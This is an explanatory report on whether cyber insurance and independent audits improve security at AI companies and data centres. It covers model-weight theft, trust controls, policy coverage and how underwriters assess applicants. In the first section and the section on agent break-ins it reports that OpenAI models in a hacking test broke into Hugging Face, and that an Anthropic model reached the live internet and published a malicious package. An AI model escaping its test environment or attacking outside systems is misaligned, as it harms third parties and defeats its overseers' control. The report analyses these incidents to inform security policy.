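# Cyber insurance and independent security audits as incentives for better security at AI companies and data centres

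## What AI facilities must protect, and how insurance and audits could help

Cyber insurance is a contract under which an insurer, for a yearly fee, pays for losses that a company suffers when someone attacks its computer systems or when those systems fail. An independent security audit is an examination of a company's defences by people outside the company, who report what they find. Insurers have sold policies against hackers since 1998, and for much of that time economists and lawyers have debated whether insurance and audits lead companies to protect themselves better than they otherwise would. The companies that train and run advanced AI are the newest case. A great deal hangs on their security, and outsiders can see little of it: Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the way these companies build and safeguard their systems as largely opaque to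 users, insurers, investors and policymakers. (Two of the paper's many authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which earns money from insuring AI.)

An AI facility here means all the data centres, computer clusters, offices and internal networks that an AI company uses to train, store and run its models. The definition includes offices because a thief may get in more easily through an engineer's laptop than through a guarded server hall.

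### What an AI facility holds, and who could do harm there

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on these files because the expensive data, research and computing time used to develop a model all go into them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that period. Running a copied model costs very little by comparison; RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also avoids the filters and monitoring on the developer's public service, so the theft of a sufficiently capable model could hurt people who have never dealt with the company.

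Training code and know-how are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, estimates that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival who learns such a method saves years of work. The method may be in source code, a chat message or a researcher's memory, and it can leak in a short conversation.

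AI companies hold the documents, code and questions that customers send to their models, which exposes them to the same privacy losses as any cloud business. Their computing power is also worth stealing. *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) describes a hacking tool, for sale on a criminal forum, that runs on access keys stolen from customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The buyer enters the keys, sets a budget and chooses targets, and the owner of the keys gets the bill. These thefts hit customers' accounts, but they show that criminals already treat access to AI computing as something to buy and sell.

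Finally, AI companies run AI agents inside their own networks. These are models that receive a task in plain language, make a plan and then act on it, for instance by writing code or launching experiments. An agent needs accounts and permissions to do this work, so it is both an asset to protect and something that can do damage.

The outside attackers on that second list range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states. RAND counted 38 routes by which someone could get at model weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of the device it plugs into. Employees are also a risk, because they already have access and an adversary can bribe them, threaten them or get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many of the routes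 but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Suppliers add to the risk, because a facility also depends on the security of the companies that provide its software, chips and maintenance. RAND recommends that facilities facing organised crime check their suppliers, including those that provide air conditioning.

Agents became a serious concern on this list in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the test omitted the filters that normally stop such behaviour because it was meant to measure the models' maximum ability. Anthropic had a similar incident, described in Hinton's *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (2026). The company's model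 Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise about a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the live internet. It opened a disposable email account and published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that examine suspicious software, so the harm was probably slight. Firewalls meant to keep intruders out do little to stop an attack like this, which started inside the facility without a break-in.

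### Trust controls

Trust controls are the rules and mechanisms that set what each person, supplier and AI agent may do inside an AI facility, and check that they stay within those limits. Vetting means that the company looks into a person's history before granting access to anything sensitive. Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its current task requires, which limits what an attacker can reach with a stolen account. Two-person approval prevents anyone from moving or copying model weights alone. Tamper-resistant logs record who did what, and the people being monitored cannot edit them. RAND recommends protecting these logs in hardware at the stricter levels of protection.

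Limits on outgoing data make model weights harder to steal because the weights are so large. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, together with two-person approval, as part of a set of more than 100 security controls. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the secure network lets out one megabyte per second, copying the whole model takes two million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the traffic and cut it off. At a hundred megabytes per second, the same theft takes under six hours. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and expected to lower the rates over time. No similar limit protects know-how, which fits in one email. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasize dividing know-how into compartments, so that few people know the whole of a method and few machines hold it.

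The newest safeguards limit what AI agents can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the measures the company adopted after the Hugging Face incident. Code that a model writes now runs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system. OpenAI has put further barriers between risky experiments and the internet, and has cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that stay open when nobody needs them. When automated monitoring of the agents flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to halt the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

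OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored, and reports that it also delays the company's research. Good trust controls are expensive, and the company pays for all of them, even though the harm they prevent would fall partly on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to buy too little protection, which is the starting point of the case for insurance and audits.

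### How an insurance contract works

*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a mid-2000s paper by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, describes four ways a company can deal with a risk. It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, accept it and pay for any losses, reduce it with better security, or transfer it to someone else for a fee. Most companies use a mix of these. Insurance transfers risk, and it begins with underwriting, in which the insurer assesses the applicant and decides whether to offer cover and on what terms.

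A medium-sized software company might buy a year of cyber cover for a premium of $15,000, the average that the reinsurer Gen Re (a company that insures insurers) assumes in a constructed example of 10,000 such policies. The other figures here are invented. The company bears the first $50,000 of each covered loss (the retention), and the insurer pays up to $2 million above that (the limit). If a covered attack costs $800,000, the company pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $750,000. If it costs $3 million, the insurer pays $2 million and the company pays the remaining $1 million. The policy also has an exclusion for acts of war, so the company bears the full cost of those losses.

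Because of the limit, this insurer pays nothing more once damage passes $2.05 million, so it would lose the same amount in a $3 million disaster as in a $300 million one. An insurer has a financial reason to care about its customer's security only for losses that the policy covers, and only up to the limit.

Companies usually hold several policies. Cyber insurance covers a company's own costs after a breach or system outage, and often claims by people whose data the company lost. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' claims that a technology product or service failed and caused them a financial loss. General liability insurance covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as libel in advertising. Property insurance covers physical damage to the company's own buildings and equipment, such as damage from a data centre fire,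 and commonly income lost during repairs.

AI losses do not fit neatly into these four. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL named four scenarios, including a data breach involving AI and an outage at a critical AI supplier, and said that each would involve different policies. It did not name those policies, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*. Policy wording often leaves this unclear. Affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses, an exclusion expressly removes them, and silent cover is what remains when a policy does neither. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that two RAND researchers examined insurers' filings in 2026 and found silence to be the most common position.

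### What an audit adds

Underwriters usually learn about an applicant's security from questionnaires, certificates and penetration tests, which differ a good deal in what they can reveal. For example, an AI company might require two people to approve any transfer of model weights. On a questionnaire, the company states that it has this rule, and the insurer takes its word. In a certificate, a certifying body declares that the company met a named standard, within a stated scope, at a certain date. The certifying body may have examined the company seriously, but the insurer sees little of the evidence, and the standard may not mention model weights at all. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in, and they might steal one engineer's account and try to copy the weights with it. If they succeed, the rule does not work, but if they fail, the company learns only that one team could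 not find a way around it in the weeks available.

An auditor would ask for the record of every transfer in the past year, check that two authorised people approved each one, look for emergency accounts that bypass this rule, and interview the staff who work under it. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They divide the auditor's work into verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true (for example, that there were 14 transfers, all with two approvals), and evaluation, which measures how good something is (for example, whether two approvals are enough against a determined insider). An audit can use a penetration test as one piece of evidence,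 and it can end in a certificate.

An audit's result deserves more confidence when the company gave the auditor more access and the auditor relied less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four assurance levels, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They want audits to use non-public information because companies have legitimate reasons to keep secret much of what an outsider would need to know. For example, a company that published the exact layout of its defences would help attackers. An auditor can see the layout under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion.

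An auditor's conclusion can save an insurer work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that underwriters consider which standards an applicant has been audited against and met, and use the audit report where one exists. Staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company led the paper, with co-authors from several insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the people recommending this arrangement stand to sell or buy it. Customers and investors could also use the audit findings directly.

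### The argument in five premises

People have hoped that insurance would improve security since cyber insurance began. Majuca and colleagues expected policyholders to protect themselves better in order to earn a lower premium, and their history of the early market includes insurers that tried to encourage this. A 1998 policy, which the insurer Cigna offered with two technology firms, required the client to buy security assessment and monitoring. In 2001, companies that rented space in an AT&T data centre could get a discount on their insurance. These cases show that insurers were willing to set such terms, but not that their clients suffered fewer losses as a result.

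Recent writers have applied the idea to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that insurers will act as private regulators, auditing AI systems and refusing to cover unsafe designs or pricing cover out of reach. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more guarded, although he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He lists the tools available to insurers: premiums that follow each customer's risk, deductibles, conditions of cover, monitoring, refusal to insure and refusal to pay. He weighs these against moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. Insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He also reports the sceptics' evidence, including cases where insurers charged too little to win business or encouraged box-ticking.

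Taken apart, the argument that insurance and audits will raise security at AI facilities has five premises:

1. The insurer bears the loss.
2. The insurer, or an auditor on whom it relies, can observe the company's controls.
3. The price or the terms of cover vary with what they observe.
4. The company responds by improving its controls.
5. The controls that earn the reward are the ones that prevent serious harm.

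The argument needs all five, and the rule about two approvals shows how each can fail. If the policy excludes the theft of model weights, or the harm far exceeds the policy's limit, the insurer has little reason to care whether anyone follows the rule. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. If the insurer does care but sees only a ticked box, it cannot tell a company that enforces the rule from one that only wrote it down. An underwriter who can tell them apart may still charge both the same, perhaps because a competitor would.

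Even if the underwriter offers a discount for requiring a second signature, the company's managers may turn it down because the delay would set them back in a race with other laboratories. Or they may accept it, enforce the rule scrupulously, and still lose the weights through a supplier's account that the rule never covered. That failure is the hardest to notice, because every party has done what the scheme required. It has a precedent in cyber insurance, where, *Operational Agency* notes, insurers have struggled to identify which controls reduce risk most, even as their questionnaires grew longer.

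Audits can work without an insurer only if someone else fills the insurer's role in the first and third premises. A customer could do so if it would suffer from a breach and takes its business to the company with the better audit findings. The premises can also hold for one asset and fail for another. An insurer that pays for stolen customer records has a direct interest in how a company guards those records, but not necessarily in how it guards the model weights in the same building.

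## Which losses from an AI facility are insured

A security failure costs an insurer money only if the AI company suffers a loss or has to pay for someone else's, and a policy covers it. Insurers call a company's own losses first-party losses, and the sums it owes to others third-party losses. If outsiders suffer a loss but cannot win a claim against the company, its policies do not pay for the damage.

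The table applies this test to six events. It describes common policy terms, which large companies often negotiate away or add to.

| Event | Who loses | Policy that might pay | What might stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies model weights | The company, and anyone the thief later attacks with the model | Cyber, for investigation and legal costs | No cover for the value of the model itself; outsiders may have no valid claim |
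| Customer data leaks | Customers, and then the company | Cyber; technology errors and omissions | The limit; promises to customers that go beyond the company's legal duties |
| The service fails for days | The company and its customers | Cyber, for lost income | A waiting period; failure of the power grid or another utility |
| An AI agent breaks into another firm | The other firm | That firm's cyber policy; the AI company's cyber policy | Exclusions for intended harm or for AI; doubt about what counts as an attack |
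| Fire destroys the servers | The owners of the building and the chips, and their tenants | Property | The limit; an exclusion for damage that hackers cause |
| A catastrophe harms the public | The public | General liability | The limit; the new AI exclusions |

### Stolen weights and leaked data

Cyber policies pay mostly for disruption. They cover ransom payments, lost income, system recovery, forensic investigation and legal costs, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), and lost income is commonly the largest part of a claim. If a thief quietly copies a model's weights, the company still has its model and its service still runs, so the insured loss may be no more than the cost of investigating the theft and taking legal advice.

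A company whose model is stolen loses the advantage of being the only one with it. Cyber insurers commonly decline to pay for the lost commercial value of a trade secret, partly because that value is hard to agree on. A model that cost $200 million to train could be worth several times that to a rival when it is released, and very little two years later.

The harm that a thief does with the copy falls on other people. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) treats attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI systems as separate exposures, but a theft of weights is an attack of the first kind that can lead to attacks of the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals use a stolen model to break into 400 companies and do $2 billion of damage, while the AI company spends $6 million on investigators and lawyers. With a retention of $1 million, the AI company's insurer pays $5 million,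 equal to 0.25% of the damage. If a new control cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 2% to 1%, it would save the victims an average of $20 million a year and the insurer $50,000. An insurer looking only at this policy would have little reason to push for the control.

The victims could sue the AI company, and whether they would win depends on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a RAND primer, covers the liability of developers whose models inflict large-scale harm or help others to inflict it. In a negligence claim, the victims would ordinarily have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and persuade the court to treat that failure as a cause of their loss even though a criminal's decision came in between. If they win, the insurer pays up to the policy limit,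 provided that no exclusion applies, but if they lose, it pays at most for the company's lawyers.

An insurer could also lose money through its other customers, since many of the 400 victims would have their own cyber policies. If insurance covered half of the victims' damage, an insurer with 5% of the cyber market would pay them $50 million, ten times the payment under the AI company's policy. It would then have a financial interest in how the AI company guards its weights, even if it had never insured that company. But its competitors would receive the other 95% of the savings from any effort it made to improve that security, so it has little reason to make the effort alone.

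Leaked customer data fits the first premise much better. The company has to notify its customers, investigate, answer regulators and perhaps pay compensation, and insurers designed cyber policies to cover these costs. An insurer that wants to avoid paying them will care about how the company manages access rights, logs and staff accounts, and some of those controls also protect the model weights.

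Not every control protects both model weights and customer records, however. Slowing outgoing connections to one megabyte per second would delay the theft of weights for weeks, but a ten-gigabyte file of customer records could still be copied out in less than three hours. An insurer worried about the records therefore has no particular reason to ask for the control that most hinders the theft of weights.

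### Outages and fires

When an AI service fails, its owner loses income, and a cyber policy may replace part of it. Business interruption cover typically starts after a waiting period of some hours and pays the profit the company would have made plus the costs it still has to meet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Most customers pay again once the service returns, but if a week's outage permanently lost the company a fifth of that week's revenue, the loss would be about $256 million.

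Dedicated AI policies are small by comparison. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and a $25 million one from Armilla, another specialist. Both are liability policies, so they would not replace lost income, but they give an idea of how much insurers in this young market are willing to risk on one customer.

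The customers may lose more than the developer, and some of their policies cover income lost when a supplier fails. This creates an accumulation risk for insurers, because thousands of policyholders could claim for the same outage. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said in a press report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues found no product on public sale that covers this build-up of losses across many policyholders.

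Fire is an older risk, but it is hard to get enough cover for it. In August 2026 the chief executive of AIG, one of the largest American insurers, said that the AI data-centre boom was maxing out insurers, according to a headline in Claims Journal. A large data centre holds billions of dollars' worth of chips at one site, where a single fire or tornado can damage them all. Each insurer limits how much it will risk at one site, so a broker combines cover from many insurers. In a hypothetical case where a site is worth $20 billion and 25 insurers will each risk $200 million, the broker can place $5 billion of cover, a quarter of the value. The owner can look for more insurers, buy only enough cover for the worst fire that engineers consider plausible, or bear the remaining risk itself.

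A shortage of this kind lets insurers choose among applicants and refuse a site with poor fire walls or careless guards. Lenders add to the pressure because they usually require property insurance before they finance a building. But the property insurer wants the building and its contents to survive. Guards and badge checks may also stop someone from walking out with a disk, but sprinklers don't protect the weights from theft. The policyholder may also not be the AI company. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers with their own insurers may own much of the hardware behind such commitments.

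An attack over the network can also cause physical damage, for example if someone tampers with the cooling system until the chips overheat. A company's property and cyber policies may both exclude such a loss. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread around the world, and insurers faced claims under policies that were not written with hacking in mind. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then told its members to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses, and many property insurers excluded them. Cyber insurers commonly exclude physical damage, so a company that wants cover for a hacked cooling system may have to ask for it specifically.

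### When an agent breaks into another firm

In the July 2026 incident described in the first section, OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. For Hugging Face this was close to an ordinary hack, because an outsider got in without permission. A typical cyber policy would pay for the investigation and repairs, as long as its definition of an attacker does not require a human being. The insurer could then usually take over Hugging Face's right to sue OpenAI and try to recover its money. Insurers call this subrogation, and it can shift the cost of an attack back to the company whose controls failed.

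It is harder to say which policy would cover OpenAI's liability. Technology errors and omissions insurance probably would not, because Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer for this test. General liability insurance probably would not either, because the attack caused no injury or physical damage. The liability part of a cyber policy is the most likely to apply, since it often covers harm that spreads from the policyholder's network to someone else's.

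Even there, an insurer might invoke the usual exclusion for harm that the policyholder intended or expected. OpenAI intended its models to attack something, though not Hugging Face. The company could reply that an attack on the wrong target is an accident, and a court would have to decide.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Harm can be foreseeable without anyone expecting it, so OpenAI could lose that argument and still be insured. But the more evidence California produces that staff saw the danger coming, the stronger an insurer's case for refusing to pay. Any penalties the state wins may be uninsurable, since many jurisdictions restrict insurance against punishment.

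The break-in has not yet tested policy wording as a large claim would. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies, and Claims Journal noted that the incidents caused no reported damage.

Insurers nevertheless began to review their policies. Claims Journal's account draws on eight executives and on analysts. Most of the insurers it describes, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were clarifying how existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE held that the cyber policy still pays if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Some executives reported talk of narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations at once. Another would exclude losses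 from costly decisions by an agent working as designed, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

Karthik Ramakrishnan, the head of Armilla, thought the hard cases would be those with no conventional attacker and no misused password. Armilla sells policies for such cases, so he has an interest in calling them hard, but the problem is real. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an AI agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent instead exploits a flaw, moves through the systems and exposes sensitive data. Many cyber policies pay only after a specific security event such as unauthorised access, so they may not cover this loss, because the company had authorised the agent.

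This wording may give companies a reason to restrict what AI agents can access inside their facilities. If a company gives each agent only the access its task requires, an agent that goes beyond that task has clearly exceeded its authority, and the company has a better claim. If the company gives its agents access to the whole network, the insurer can argue that nothing unauthorised took place. This would influence how a company sets permissions only if it read its policy closely and expected to need it.

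### Silent cover, affirmative cover and the new exclusions

A policy that covers accidental injuries without mentioning AI may well pay when an AI system causes one. This is called silent cover, and it is easy to mistake for no cover. The insurer and the policyholder don't know whether the policy will pay until there is a claim, and a large sum may then depend on wording that was written without AI in mind.

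*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published in September 2026, provides the best evidence on how common this is in the United States. They compared the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators with databases of AI incidents, records of federal lawsuits and state laws. Hinton (2026) explains in *RAND Read The Filings* that they could identify directly from the filings which insurers exclude AI. They inferred the silent group, which was the largest, by elimination. An insurer could belong to different groups in different lines of business, for example if it excluded AI from one kind of liability policy but did not mention it in another.

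The filings cover the admitted market, in which state-licensed insurers sell mostly standard policies. Romanosky and Robinson found no standalone AI policy there. Insurers that take on unusual or very large risks often work outside this system, in the surplus lines market, and a leading AI developer would probably buy much of its cover there. The study is therefore a better guide to the policies of an ordinary business that uses a chatbot than to those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

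The exclusions vary widely in scope. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions.

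The insurer W. R. Berkley filed an exclusion that applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, the training of employees, and a company's public statements about its AI. The exclusion might remove a small part of a bank's cover, but it would leave very little cover for a company whose whole business is developing and deploying AI.

Some insurers, by contrast, explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re insures developers and users against losses including those from poor model performance, bias and privacy violations. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policy for companies that build their own AI, covering poisoned training data (data that someone has corrupted to make the model misbehave), infringement of rights in the data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Coalition covers AI-related failures of computer security and payments made on faked instructions. Poisoned data and security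 failures are risks inside an AI facility, but Hinton doesn't list model theft among the risks that any of these insurers cover.

Past losses do little to draw insurers' attention to the theft of model weights. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in the database that RAND examined, 150 concern intellectual property or improper training by developers. Of 713 public incidents in a separate database, 599 involve misinformation and deepfakes. An underwriter who used these records to assess an AI developer would ask about copyright first, and might never ask who can copy the weights.

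Leung and colleagues started with threats instead of filings. They listed 55 kinds of AI threat, from hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) to rogue agents, and 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged whether the product expressly covered the threat, excluded it or left it unclear, or whether there was no public position. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence and settled any remaining doubt cautiously.

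About two thirds of the pairs showed no public position. The remaining 461 divided as follows:

| What the public material indicated | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Express cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues found a majority for express cover, whereas RAND found that silence is the most common position, but the two studies counted different things. Leung and colleagues selected 14 of their 26 products because they offered AI cover, and they counted a threat as covered if the product's publicity named it. They did not examine signed contracts, and they describe their figure for express cover as an upper limit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy scored highest, with 44 of the 55 threats, because the company describes its product broadly. The score does not measure how often the policy would pay.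 The same method can understate the reach of Verisk's exclusions. The coders counted only the three threats that the wording directly captured, although a court could read the phrase "arising out of" much more widely.

Eight products expressly claim to cover disclosure of sensitive information, and eight claim to cover poisoned data. None expressly covers or excludes the combination of access that makes an AI agent easiest to hijack: private data, material from untrusted sources, and a way to send messages out. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. In a companion paper, they compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three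 covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing from it, and argues that an uninsured activity is in effect forbidden for many businesses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and that explicit AI cover will start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about ordinary businesses, whose AI losses resemble losses that insurers already understand, but it is less clear that their argument extends to the few companies whose models everyone else depends on. CSIS's argument does not fit those companies well either, because they have carried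 on without the cover they wanted.

If a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI losses, the insurer may be legally required to pay for them. But an insurer that has not noticed this exposure will not ask about the controls that would reduce it. A large claim would make the insurer notice, though it might respond by excluding AI losses instead of inspecting the facility.

### What the leading developers can insure

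Reports about the developers' own policies are few and mostly second-hand. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover for new AI risks as its potential lawsuits might require. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with one developer's policy disagreed about its size but agreed that it fell far short of what a series of multibillion-dollar claims could cost.

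Some developers have therefore considered self-insurance, setting aside their own or their investors' money to pay for losses. Anthropic has had to do something similar after the fact. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used, and Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that part of this would come from the company's own funds. The settlement equalled nearly 5% of the $32 billion that Anthropic had raised from investors by then. According to Sellers, Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus confirms that insurance did not pay the whole sum.

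A company that self-insures pays for its own losses, so it has every reason to prevent them and moral hazard does not arise. But it has no outside insurer with money at stake, which might have inspected its controls and refused to cover the weakest of them.

Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no limit on the amount. Leung and colleagues describe the indemnities that AI developers give their customers as narrow, since no developer will accept liability for every use of its model, but an indemnity that covers few kinds of loss can still be uncapped. Insurance policies have limits, so a large enough claim under an uncapped indemnity would exhaust the company's cover and leave it to pay the rest. Sellers also mentions rising prices for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims against a company's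 managers personally. This insurance may give an insurer a reason to ask what the managers have told investors about security.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that catastrophic losses could exceed the capacity of individual insurers and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company also doubts insurers' expertise. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from later complaints by shareholders, and they tend to mention every danger they can think of, but the arithmetic supports this one.

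The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which profits when people take such risks seriously, has estimated that an AI catastrophe could do around $100 billion of direct damage, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports. Munich Re puts the whole world's cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. A single event of that size would consume more than six years of premiums, even if insurers had no other claims to pay. (Abraham and Sharkey give $16.6 billion for the United States alone, so the two estimates must measure the market differently, but the conclusion would be much the same.)

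Policy wording would probably rule out most of the claims before insurers' capacity to pay became a problem. Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury and physical damage, so if a stolen or runaway model contributed to deaths and destruction, the natural claim would be on general liability insurance. Verisk's new clauses let insurers exclude these losses from general liability policies when generative AI causes them. An insurer that did not adopt the clauses would still owe no more than the policy's limit.

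The company pays losses above the insurance limit until its money runs out. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A $100 billion judgment would take about three quarters of it, and the company has already committed far more than that to computing. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. If a disaster would cost $300 billion, a control that reduced the damage to $200 billion would save neither the insurer nor the company anything, because both amounts exceed what they could pay together. Proposed mutual insurers and state backstops are meant to cover the losses that remain.

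## How insurers judge security before they sell cover

An insurer that covers security failures has a reason to find out how likely they are. But it has limited time, and applicants know far more about their own defences than it does. Companies with poor security have the most to gain from buying cover. An insurer that cannot recognise them will charge them too little and attract more of them, a problem economists call adverse selection.

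### From application to offer

Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, asked nine insurance firms how they assess applicants for cyber cover. Eight regularly used an application form (called a proposal form in Britain), and seven interviewed the applicant's IT team by telephone. Four gathered outside intelligence, three used automated tools, and only one carried out on-site audits. Automated scanning has spread since then, but insurers still assess large applicants in much the same order.

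An AI company might want $300 million of cover (the figures in this example are invented). Its broker would divide this among twelve insurers at $25 million each and help the company fill in one form, for the lead insurer. The other eleven might get a copy, but Woods found that insurers other than the lead sometimes get no form at all.

Some insurers then use software to scan the company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses that any attacker could find, such as an unpatched web server or a remote login page that should not be public. Trout and colleagues report that these scans take minutes and have made it practical to insure many more small businesses, though insurers still examine large and complicated clients more closely.

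For a large client, that closer examination is mostly a meeting in which the company's security staff present their defences to all the insurers at once and take questions. If twelve insurers attend a two-hour meeting and the presentation takes an hour, each has five minutes for questions. The underwriters Woods interviewed disagreed about how useful these meetings are. Several said that a call gave them a sense of the applicant's "security culture", while one said the calls were often a waste of time because the people on the line didn't have the answers. That underwriter also asked for the head of security's CV, reasoning that anyone insuring a single plane would want to see the pilot's.

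The underwriter may also read certificates, audit reports and penetration test results. Site visits are rarer in cyber insurance because insurers consider them expensive and applicants find them intrusive. They are rarer still when several insurers share a large risk. An insurer with a twelfth of the risk, for example, would get only a twelfth of any savings from a visit it paid for alone. Property insurers commonly send engineers to large sites, but they inspect the building rather than the controls on access to model weights.

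Finally, the underwriter refuses the risk or offers cover with a limit, a retention, exclusions and often conditions. A typical condition might give the company 30 days to require a second proof of identity from every administrator. Woods's interviewees said that many technical controls would not necessarily change the price but could decide whether they offered cover. How closely they questioned applicants also depended on the market. One underwriter said that when too many insurers were chasing customers, people avoided awkward questions because they were "desperate to get the revenue in".

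### What each method could reveal about trust controls

The table shows the most that each of these methods could reveal about five trust controls, assuming the applicant cooperates and the insurer asks the right questions.

| Trust control | Application form | Outside scan | Shared live data | Site visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Whether the company has a vetting policy | Nothing | Whether anyone has access before vetting ends | A sample of vetting files; interviews with staff |
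| Two-person approval for moving weights | Whether the rule exists | Nothing | Each transfer and who approved it | Whether emergency accounts bypass the rule |
| Least privilege | Whether the company reviews access rights | Login pages open to the internet | How many accounts can read the weights, and how many of them nobody uses | Whether staff share accounts to save time |
| Logging | Whether the company keeps logs, and for how long | Nothing | Gaps in the logs | Who could edit or delete them |
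| Limits on AI agents | Whether agents run in a sandbox | Traces of an agent that has already escaped | Which tools agents use, and which attempts the system blocks | Whether the sandbox holds, and how staff respond to an alarm |

The column for outside scans is nearly empty because these controls operate inside the company's network. A scan can find a way into the network, but it cannot show who is allowed to access what once inside. For AI agents, a scan can reveal a failure only after it has happened. When Anthropic's model published a malicious package in a public repository, outsiders could see the package, but the limits on the model had already failed.

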